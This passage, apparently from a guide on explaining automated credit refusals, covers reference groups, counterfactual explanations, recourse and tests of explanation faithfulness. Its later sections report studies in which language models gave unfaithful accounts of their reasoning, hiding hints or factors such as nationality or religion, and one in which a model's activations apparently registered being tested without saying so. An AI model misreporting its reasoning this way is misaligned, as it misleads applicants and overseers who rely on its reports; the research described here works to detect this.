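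For 32% of the refused applicants, the main reason changed with the group they were compared against. One applicant had a recent serious payment problem and was using 53% of their available credit. When this applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the main reason was the payment problem. It became credit use when the comparison was with people who had passed despite similar payment problems, because they were using only 27% of their available credit on average.

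Because the records were simulated, the researchers knew each applicant's true risk and could test how much the trained model's errors mattered. Replacing the trained model with the true one, while keeping the reference people the same, changed the top reason for only about 7% of applicants. In this simulation, the choice of reference people affected the explanation far more than the model's errors did. The 32% figure might be quite different at a real bank.

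Both of their reference groups were people at or slightly above the pass mark, so a lender could defend either under the American commentary. Choosing between the commentary's two methods therefore doesn't settle the list of reasons, because the lender still has to decide which of the people who narrowly passed to compare the applicant with.

### What to state alongside the reasons

A lender that sends a list of reasons should say whom it compared the applicant with. Regulation B doesn't require this, and the European ruling on phone contracts doesn't mention reference groups either. But without it, nobody can tell whether "income" means that the applicant earns less than most people who apply or less than those who just qualify. One sentence is enough:

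> We compared your application with those of people who narrowly qualified. Your income lowered your score most, followed by your time at your address and then your late payment.

The rest can stay in the lender's records, where an auditor, a regulator or a court can find it. The records should identify the version of the model, its score, the method for calculating the weights, the grouping of the data, the treatment of missing factors and the members of the reference group on that date. If the method only estimates the weights, the records should also show how many samples it used. In Sarpong and Commey's credit example, all this takes a short paragraph, including a warning that two of the factors, income and the ratio of debt to income, are closely correlated, so the method gives too little weight to their joint effect.

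Before sending any notices, the lender should check whether different reasonable reference groups produce different top reasons. It could run the comparison on a few hundred old refusals, as Sudjianto and Burakov did with simulated ones. Where the top reason often changes, the safest notice names every factor that ranks near the top in any comparison, even if this takes five reasons instead of four. For the loan, the notice would name all three factors, including the late payment that may not be the applicant's.

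A lender that includes numbers with its reasons has to be especially careful about what they mean. When this applicant is compared with people who barely passed, the late payment accounts for 3 points of the gap. Removing it would raise the score by 15 points, because the people in the comparison had late payments too, but an applicant who read "your late payment accounts for 3 points" would naturally expect a gain of only 3. Even in comparisons where the late payment is the top reason, removing it alone wouldn't get this applicant the loan.

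## Saying what would have changed the decision

An applicant may know that income, time at the address and a late payment counted against them without knowing what it would have taken to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to be different, such as "with an income of 3,900 euros, you would have got the loan". The CJEU suggested that this kind of information might be enough to explain a credit score. Computer scientists now have dozens of ways to produce counterfactual explanations, but with most of them, somebody still has to choose which of several true statements to show the applicant.

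### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2017) complained in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to each other.

According to this research, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls that alternative the "foil", and people often don't state it. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may mean "instead of approving me", "when you approved my neighbour" or "when you lent to me three years ago". The answer to the question about the neighbour is whatever differs between the two files, so mentioning a late payment that appears in both won't help.

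People also expect an explanation to give only one or two of the many causes. An adult explaining to a child why a bouncing ball stops doesn't need to trace the causes back to the Big Bang. People adapt their explanations to what they think the listener already believes, and they find statistics unsatisfying without a cause behind them. An applicant who is told that people who have lived at an address for a short time repay less often will probably ask why.

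The evidence includes both philosophical argument and experiments. In one experiment, Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they judged whether a collision had sent a ball through a gate. Their eyes followed the path the ball would have taken without the collision, which is good evidence that people imagine alternatives when they judge causes. But colliding balls are very different from credit decisions, and most of the research concerns people explaining everyday events to other people. Miller's view that this research applies to AI is plausible but needs separate testing. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites a study of self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding, though they did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

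Miller also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. A lender shouldn't take this advice, because it has an interest in what the applicant does next.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are not quite the same, though *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate them. A contrastive explanation describes the difference between two outcomes. Producing a counterfactual explanation requires searching for a small change in the inputs that would lead to the other outcome.

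### Searching for the smallest change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt had just argued, with Luciano Floridi, that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, and the paper presented counterfactuals as something organisations could offer even without a legal duty to explain. In its example, a person with an income of £30,000 is told that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

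Wachter and colleagues thought that telling people what would have changed a decision could help them understand it, find grounds to contest it, and see what to change before applying again. A lender can give such a counterfactual without explaining how its model works inside, so the method suits neural networks and protects trade secrets. They wanted organisations to give counterfactuals for favourable decisions too, whether or not a computer had decided alone.

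The search looks for the altered data x′ that solve:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the applicant's real data, here an income of 20 (in hundreds of euros), 3 years and 1 late payment.
- x′ is an altered version of these data.
- f is the model, which stays fixed, so f(x′) is the score the altered data would get.
- y′ is the score to reach, here 60.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real and the altered data.
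- λ sets how much missing the target matters compared with staying close to the real data.

This search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the data, which is the reverse of training. The computer starts with random values for x′, reduces the total step by step, and raises λ until the score is close enough to 60. Different starting values can produce different answers.

The distance needs a common scale, because nobody can directly compare 100 euros with a year at an address. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the factor's median absolute deviation (MAD):

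d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

To find the median absolute deviation (MAD) for income, the lender takes the median income, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those gaps. A change of one MAD is therefore a typical difference between people. Adding up the sizes of the changes, instead of their squares, also tends to leave most factors unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

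The three researchers showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With plain squared distances, the search gave students impossible values for race, such as 0.3 when only 0 and 1 were valid. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the MAD distance, it changed only the exam score and, for Black students, race.

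This distance doesn't work for every input to the loan formula. Suppose the MAD is 500 euros for income and 2 years for time at the address. Applicants average only 0.2 late payments, so most have none. The median and the MAD for late payments are therefore both 0, and the distance formula divides by zero. Someone at the lender has to choose a scale for late payments by hand.

If removing one late payment counts as 1 unit, the nearest counterfactual is no late payment and an income of 2,400 euros, at a distance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. If it counts as 4 units, on the grounds that late payments are rare, that counterfactual is at a distance of 4.8, and the nearest is instead an income of 3,900 euros, at a distance of 3.8. The late payment no longer appears in the explanation, although the model and the applicant's file are the same.

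### Several true answers and who picks one

All the statements in this table are true of the same refusal.

| What changes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 56 | Refusal |
| No late payment, income of 2,400 euros | 60 | Approval |
| No late payment, 5 years at the address | 60 | Approval |
| Income of 3,900 euros | 60 | Approval |
| 13 years at the address | 61 | Approval |

The best choice depends on whether the late payment is the applicant's. If it belongs to someone else, the applicant needs to know that it counted and that correcting it alone won't be enough. If it is theirs, they can't undo it. Until it leaves the file, they would need to nearly double their income, stay at their address for another ten years, or combine smaller changes, such as an income of 2,500 euros and 10 years at the address. This is discouraging, but it is better for them to learn it from the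 explanation than from another refusal.

The lender doesn't know whether the late payment entry is wrong, so it should give at least one counterfactual that includes the late payment and one that doesn't. A search for the single nearest counterfactual won't do this reliably. Wachter and colleagues rightly point out that without counterfactuals, someone with a huge file would have to check every item. But the counterfactual they get may not include the incorrect item, which weakens the claim that counterfactuals help people contest decisions.

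*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes this choice as a new form of power for the lender. The lender can use it in subtler ways than hiding a late payment. Because lenders also set interest rates, a counterfactual has to describe how to get a loan on particular terms, and the lender could choose the rate that earns it the most. A careful borrower might follow the advice without learning that another change would have led to a cheaper loan.

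Outsiders would struggle to catch a lender cherry-picking its explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) considered auditors with different amounts of access and found that even those who could see the whole procedure might not detect it. Honest choices of settings changed the usual quality measures, such as distance and the number of factors altered, more than deliberate selection did.

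An obvious remedy is to give the applicant several answers, or a tool for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist because this could reveal the model. Anyone who assumes the loan formula is a simple sum can work out the whole rule from three sentences. If 2 more years and 400 more euros of income both close the same gap, a year counts as much as 200 euros. The required income falls from 3,900 to 2,400 euros without the late payment, so a late payment cancels out 1,500 euros of income.

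That is a weak reason to withhold the answers here, because an honest account of the 41 reveals nearly as much. With a complex model, the greater risk comes from a tool that people can query thousands of times.

### Changes people can't make

Recourse means the steps a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. People can't make themselves younger, so most methods let the lender rule out certain changes. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) sorts factors into three groups: those that can't change, such as race; those that can change but not directly, such as a credit score; and those a person can act on, such as a bank balance.

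*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined explanations that named up to four factors, as American refusal notices do. It found that some people refused credit would have been refused whatever they did, and that standard methods of weighing factors could still point them to factors that were no help. An applicant therefore can't tell from a list of main reasons alone whether they could do anything to get approved.

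What people can change also differs from person to person. A tenant whose lease is ending can't decide to stay another two years. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on simulated loan applicants modelled on German credit data. Their most thorough search, which accepted only realistic results, found workable advice for 96% of applicants who could change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The share fell to 54% for those who could change two of these and 22% for those who could change only one. A faster method found an answer for 84% of the last group, but only about a quarter of its answers were realistic.

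The researchers chose at random which factors each simulated person could change, so the percentages may not hold for real borrowers. A drop is unsurprising, but its size suggests that a lender that assumes everyone can change every factor will greatly overestimate how many people it is helping.

Barocas and colleagues see a paradox. To give advice that fits someone's life, the lender would have to know about their health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade the privacy of the person it was meant to help. Budde and colleagues propose a partial solution, which is to ask people beforehand to mark what they can't change and rank the rest by difficulty. A tenant could then rule out staying at their current address without telling the lender why.

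That doesn't solve everything, because people have goals unrelated to the loan. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one just because a lender rewards long employment.

### Changes that bring other changes with them

The search assumes that income, time at an address and late payments can each change without affecting the others. Suppose an applicant scores 56 after the lender corrects their file, and the lender tells them that an income of 2,400 euros would be enough. They move to another city for a job that pays this amount. The higher income adds 4 points, but the move removes the 6 points they had for 3 years at their old address. When they apply again, they score 54, which is lower than before.

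Linked changes can also help the applicant. If the applicant stays where they are for another year and gets a 200-euro rise, they score 30 + 22 + 8 = 60.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest set of data that would have changed the decision, and use a causal model to work out everything the action would change. In their example, a bank lends if salary plus five times savings reaches 225,000 dollars. Someone with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 falls short. Under a standard counterfactual, they would need a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, raising the salary to 85,000 also adds 3,000 to savings, which is enough because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

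They also tried their method on 50 people whom a model trained on German credit data had classed as risky. Advice that ignored causes required an average of 39% more effort with one kind of model and 65% more with another. It would have had one 32-year-old man wait six years, when waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars less would have been enough. The researchers again used a formula to measure effort, and they estimated the causal links from the data, so these figures show that ignoring causes can add a lot of effort but not how much it would add for real borrowers.

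Wachter and colleagues anticipated the objection. They replied that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors without a causal model. They are right about errors, since removing a stranger's late payment from an applicant's credit file doesn't change the applicant's income or address. But their reply is a poor defence of counterfactuals as advice, which was another of their three aims.

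A lender without a good causal model can still tell the applicant what not to change. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who hears only "earn more" may not know that length of employment also counts, and may lose the benefit of it by changing jobs. In the loan example, adding "if you stay at your present address" would be enough.

Partial progress towards a target can also backfire, and so can overshooting it. If a model favours people with two to four years in a job over people with five, as in one of their examples, someone who stays too long may do worse. The loan formula doesn't have this problem, because every extra year adds 2 points.

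### Models that change before the person applies again

The applicant will reach five years at the address in two years, and the lender may retrain its model before then. If the new version gave 1 point for each year at the address instead of 2, the applicant would score 55 with no late payment and 5 years at the address.

People who follow the advice can cause the model to change. If thousands of applicants stay at an address only to qualify for a loan, time at an address may stop predicting repayment, and a retrained model will then give it less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice performatively valid if it still works after people have acted on it and the lender has adopted the best model for the new data.

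Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep using the old model for people it has already advised, or promise them the loan if they meet the stated conditions within a certain time. A promise would make lenders more careful about what they recommend. But it could also force them to lend during a recession to people they no longer expect to repay. Lenders would therefore want a short deadline, such as six months, which would not help an applicant who must live at the same address for two more years.

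Researchers have also designed methods whose advice should still work after the model changes. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) compared 27 methods for generating recourse and found that none was best overall. They tested seven of the more robust methods by producing advice from one set of German credit records and checking it against a model trained on another. With neural networks, between 34% and 100% of the advice still worked, depending on the method. The method that reached 100% failed completely with a neural network on a dataset of American defendants.

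More robust advice can also be harder to follow. On a credit dataset with 20 features, some of these methods changed all 20. Others changed only one, but Ahmed and colleagues warn that changing so few features often produces less realistic profiles or advice that stops working when the data shift. A lender therefore has to test several methods on its own model, preferably on both an older and a newer version. The main comparison used at most 50 people for each combination, so small differences between methods shouldn't determine which one the lender chooses.

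### Discrimination that a true answer can hide

Suppose another applicant moved to the country a year ago, earns 2,600 euros and has never paid late. Their score is 30 + 26 + 2 = 58. With the MAD distances used earlier, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 2,800 euros. That is correct, but the applicant won't learn from it that one more year at their address would also have been enough, or that their short stay there counted at all.

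Naming the address wouldn't reveal indirect discrimination either. The formula has no field for ethnic origin, so no counterfactual can include it. Everyone could get accurate advice even if people from one ethnic group were refused far more often under the rule.

A model that uses race can still produce counterfactuals that don't mention it. In the law-school test, Black students could have learned from their counterfactuals that the network treated them worse, but white students' counterfactuals gave no sign that it used race. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race mattered to the decision, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They think large statistical studies are better at finding bias.

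Barocas and colleagues add that a search for easy changes is likely to pass over characteristics nobody can change. If race contributed most to a refusal, the applicant may get a seemingly helpful explanation about income and believe they could have controlled the outcome. Someone deciding whether to contest a refusal may most need to know about the factor they can't change.

Developers can train a model to depend less on fixed characteristics, but *Counterfactual Training* (2026) warns that changeable factors may carry much of the same information. One example is time at an address, which anyone can in principle increase. The paper also notes that a model's owner could misuse the technique to steer explanations towards factors that some groups find harder to change.

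A regulator could compare the advice different groups receive, as well as the refusals. If the lender typically tells one group to earn 200 euros more and another to earn 900 more, that difference is worth investigating, even if every letter is accurate. The comparison should allow for what each person is able to change, because Budde and colleagues found that ignoring individual limits can hide differences between groups.

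### Asking a language model what would have changed its answer

A lender that uses a language model to decide could ask it for a counterfactual, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found this unreliable. Models asked to alter an input so that their own prediction would change usually succeeded, but made much larger alterations than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible alteration, they usually changed too little and the prediction stayed the same. An applicant might therefore be told that they needed 6,000 euros a month when 3,900 would have been enough, or that 2,100 would be enough when it wouldn't.

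*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at producing alterations that changed their own predictions, and that most alterations stayed close to the original text. A lender should still test such an answer before sending it. It can run the altered application through the same model several times to see whether the decision changes, then try smaller changes to see whether the applicant could do less.

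## Checking that the explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the decision, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network and tells the applicant in a letter that 3 years at one address is too short. The letter is equally plausible whether the network gave the time at that address much weight or none. The EU's highest court requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so the lender has to know how much weight the network gave it. The lender can't learn this from the letter alone.

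*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. This seems right, because an applicant who believes a false explanation will try to fix the wrong thing, whereas a bizarre explanation would at least prompt a complaint.

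When a decision comes from the loan formula, anyone can check the letter by redoing the sum, which is a good reason to use an interpretable model if it is accurate enough. A neural network has no list of true reasons to check the letter against, so researchers test explanations indirectly, by observing how the model behaves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these tests can vary with the model and the task.

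### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest tests require only that someone can run the model again:

1. Record the model's score for the real application.
2. Change a factor that the letter names and leave everything else alone. The score should move.
3. Undo that change, then change a factor that the letter omits. The score should stay roughly where it was.

Suppose a letter about the original loan formula names only the late payment. Removing the late payment raises the score from 41 to 56, so the letter passes the first test. The decision is still a refusal, so a tester who looked only at the decision would wrongly conclude that the late payment made no difference. Raising the income from 2,000 to 2,500 euros adds 5 points, so the letter has omitted a factor that affects the score. No short letter about a model with a thousand factors could pass a strict version of the second test.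 A more reasonable requirement is that the named factors move the score further than the omitted ones.

If a letter contains numbers, the tester can treat each one as a prediction. One measure, called infidelity, is the average of this quantity over many changes to the data:

(predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

Whether the number in the letter is faithful depends on which change it is supposed to describe. If the letter says that the late payment took away 15 points, the error is 0, because removing the late payment adds 15 points. If the letter says that the late payment accounts for 3 points, as in the comparison with people who narrowly passed, the error is (3 − 15)² = 144. But 3 is exactly right for a different change, from 1 late payment to the 0.8 that those people average.

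### Tests that contradict each other

Methods for weighing factors often disagree, and so do the tests of their results. Suppose a new model deducts 15 points if an applicant has a late payment, an overdrawn account or both. This applicant has both, but the letter mentions only the late payment. If the tester removes the late payment, the score doesn't change, because the overdrawn account still triggers the deduction, so the letter looks false. If the tester keeps the late payment and gives the applicant typical values for everything else, the deduction remains, so the letter looks true.

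Researchers call the first test comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to ambiguity rather than measurement error, since a list of reasons can mean either that the decision depended on those factors or that those factors were enough to produce it. They think the choice between these meanings should depend on the explanation's purpose.

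Both meanings can matter to a refused applicant. Someone who plans to clear the late payment and apply again needs to know whether the score depends on it. If the applicant suspects discrimination, it also matters whether ethnic origin alone was enough to trigger a deduction, even if an overdrawn account would have triggered it anyway. The lender should choose a test before it sees the results, because it has an interest in the outcome and could otherwise pick the explanation that makes it look best.

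Both tests can also create implausible applications, as SHAP can, and the score may then move only because the file is strange.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this holds for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly counted most in a neural network's decision. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on correctly labelled images with maps from one trained on the same images with shuffled labels.

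According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, failed because their maps didn't depend on the model's weights or its training data. Such a map can still look convincing because it may trace the outline of the object in the picture.

The lender could run the same test on a program that writes its refusal letters, by scrambling the network's weights and having the program write the letters again. If the program still wrote that a late payment had counted against the applicant, it would be repeating what lenders usually write, regardless of what the network had done.

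Passing this test proves little, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong. A failure may also be weaker evidence against an explanation method than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed. The result depends partly on the task, so a lender would have to run the test on loan files rather than rely on results from photographs.

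### Language models that explain themselves

A language model that decides on a loan can also write the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model to explain its decision may change that decision.

In an early demonstration in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their written reasons for choosing it did not mention the pattern.

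In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 did in 39%.

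Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90% and weren't clearly higher for larger models. Models acknowledged the hint least often when it was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (36%), and most often when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79%).

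The rise from 25% or 39% to 70% does not show progress. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, scored 75% in the later one, partly because that study's hints were more explicit and its judging more generous. The rate also depends heavily on how the reasoning is judged. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was 68% with one method and 99% with another.

The difference between the reasoning and the final answer is more relevant to a lender. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question may have no room to mention the hint. Either way, an applicant would normally receive only the final text, so a lender that uses such a model should keep the reasoning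 and compare the letter with it.

Models can give unfaithful explanations even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models giving the same answer to opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful, but not perfectly so.

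### Whether an explanation helps people predict the model

Tests with hints become less useful as models learn to ignore the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it reveals how the model decides.

They took cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model decided a case and explained itself. A second model, acting as the observer, then predicted the first model's decision on a real case that differed in at most two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

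gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%.

Explanations from all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, helped an observer, with gains between 11% and 37%. Because any sensible explanation might help a little, the researchers also swapped in explanations from other models that had reached the same decision. The models' own explanations did better by 2 to 4 percentage points. The difference was small, but it appeared in all five model families and suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its workings that an outsider doesn't have.

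But between 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. A reader of the first explanation would have expected the car to drive straight on.

These results are better than the hint studies would suggest. They also fit the earlier finding that language models are bad at stating the smallest change that would alter their own decisions, because a model may describe its criteria roughly correctly and still get the pass mark wrong. But a gain of 37% leaves most of the observers' errors uncorrected, and because it is an average, applicants can't use it to tell whether their own letter is misleading.

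### Loan decisions with unmentioned causes

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that changed language models' decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. One of their tasks used 2,500 artificial loan applications. A language model first suggested factors that might matter, then produced two versions of each application that differed in one of them. Seven other models decided on both versions. The researchers reported a factor if it consistently shifted a model's decisions and that model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

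Five of the seven models approved women about 2 percentage points more often than men, and usually did not give sex as a reason. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others, but cited religion in only 12% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

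Each explanation in that pair would look reasonable by itself, so the problem shows only when the two are compared. The method can still miss biases. It caught 85% of those the researchers planted by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants, and it can find only the factors that a person or a model suggests testing.

Training may help models explain their answers more accurately. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words or opinions into questions. They rewarded two small models for mentioning an insertion if it had changed their answer and leaving it out if it hadn't. In one example, a man stays late to finish a colleague's report, and adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer about his motive from helpfulness to taking credit. After training, the correlation between what influenced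 the models and what they mentioned rose from near zero to between 0.40 and 0.66, where 1 would be perfect.

Models trained only to predict which insertions would change their answers learned to detect the influence but still left it out of their explanations. The rewarded models kept much of their improvement on new sets of questions, but little of it carried over from one kind of insertion to the other. A lender therefore couldn't assume that a model trained to disclose the influence of a customer's opinion would also disclose that of a customer's nationality.

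### A test with 100 pairs of loan files

Suppose the invented lender uses a language model to read and decide on each application. A tester makes two copies of each of 100 old applications, identical except that one gives the applicant's nationality as local and the other as foreign. The model decides on all 200 copies and explains each decision. In 12 pairs, the decisions differ, and no explanation mentions nationality.

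The tester should first rule out chance. Language models can give different answers to the same text, so the tester runs the 100 original files twice. If about 12 decisions change between the two runs, the model is unstable and the test hasn't shown that nationality affects its decisions.

The direction of the 12 changes matters too. If nationality had no consistent effect, each change would be as likely to favour the local copy as the foreign one. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the actual one in that case.

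| Refused only as foreign | Refused only as local | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 2 | 4% |
| 9 | 3 | 15% |
| 6 | 6 | 100% |

Suppose all 12 refusals went to the foreign copies. Nationality then made the difference in those pairs, because nothing else differed, and the explanations left it out. If a refusal letter gave the applicant's debts as the reason, the debts may have counted, but they can't explain why one copy was refused and the other approved, because both had the same debts.

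The most important result is that the explanations mentioned nationality in none of the 12 pairs where it changed the decision. Reporting only overall agreement could hide this. In the other 88 pairs, nationality didn't change the decision and the explanations didn't mention it, so mention and influence agreed in 88% of pairs. Twelve pairs is also a small sample, since a model that mentioned nationality in one such case in five would still omit it from all 12 about 7% of the time. The tester should also read the explanations instead of searching them for a word, because a model might write that it had noted the applicant's nationality but considered it irrelevant, and then refuse the foreign copy anyway.

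The test doesn't show that 12% of real applicants would be affected, because that depends on how many of them are close to the pass mark. It also doesn't show why the model behaves this way, whether anyone intended it, or whether the lender broke the law. The EU's Racial Equality Directive doesn't cover differences of treatment based on nationality as such, so a claimant would have to show that ethnic origin was involved or rely on another law.

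The 88 unchanged pairs don't show that the model is fair either. Changing the nationality leaves the applicant's name, place of birth and time at the address the same, and these may still affect the model's output. For this reason, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) compares applicants with real people from the other group whose finances are similar. This comparison is more realistic, but the two people also differ in other ways, which makes it harder to isolate a cause, so a careful tester would use both methods.

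### Reading the model's internal activity

A paired test can show that nationality mattered but not how the model used it. Interpretability researchers try to find this out by studying the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing an answer.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method taught in school. That method also gives the correct answer, but the model hadn't used it.

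Tracing a calculation like this is slow. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a quicker way to get a readable description of a model's activations. They trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have kept much of the information. When Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model's activations apparently represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

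The descriptions are explanations too, so they must also be checked. The training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, but not directly for being true. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings by other methods.

Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards tools that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

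Another reason to keep working on them, according to Lindsey, is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing a refusal letter with the model's chain of thought may therefore become a weaker check.

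For the loan, a tool like this might show that the model had encoded the applicant's nationality. That wouldn't show that nationality affected the decision, because a model encodes most of what is in a file, including details that don't change the outcome. The lender would still need the paired test to find out whether it did. A lender that rents the model from another company may also have no access to its activations, although Anthropic has released versions of its tool for some open models. Running 100 pairs of files requires only the access that the lender already uses to make its decisions.

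## Writing the explanation and testing whether people understand it

A lender that has checked its explanation against its model still has to write it clearly in a letter, because even a true explanation is little use to an applicant who misreads it. The most detailed official instructions for writing one are in *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2022), from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and The Alan Turing Institute. The ICO was the UK's data protection regulator until September 2026, and the Turing is the national institute for data science and AI.

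### The current status of the British guidance

The guidance was never legally binding, and its legal chapter is now out of date. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026, as Leiu explains in *Automated decision-making* (2026). The practical part of the guidance, which begins with the ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake*, is marked as under review.

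The replacement isn't finished. From March to May 2026, the ICO (2026) consulted on a draft of its separate guidance on automated decisions. On 30 September, the Information Commission took over the ICO's work with the same powers, according to the government announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026). Six weeks later, the ICO's online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

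A lender can therefore follow the steps in the older guidance, but should look up its legal duties elsewhere. This means lenders outside Britain can use the guidance too. The fictional lender, whose figures are in euros, could follow the steps and take its duties from the GDPR.

### Six types of explanation

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* divides the possible content into six types.

| Type | What it covers | What the refused applicant might learn |
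|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in non-technical words | The score, the pass mark and the effect of each factor |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and who can review a decision | How to reach the review team, and how long a review takes |
| Data | The data behind this decision and behind the model | Income and address came from the form, the late payment from a credit agency |
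| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether this person got equal treatment | How the lender decided on applicants with similar files |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability and security | How often approved borrowers with similar scores failed to repay |
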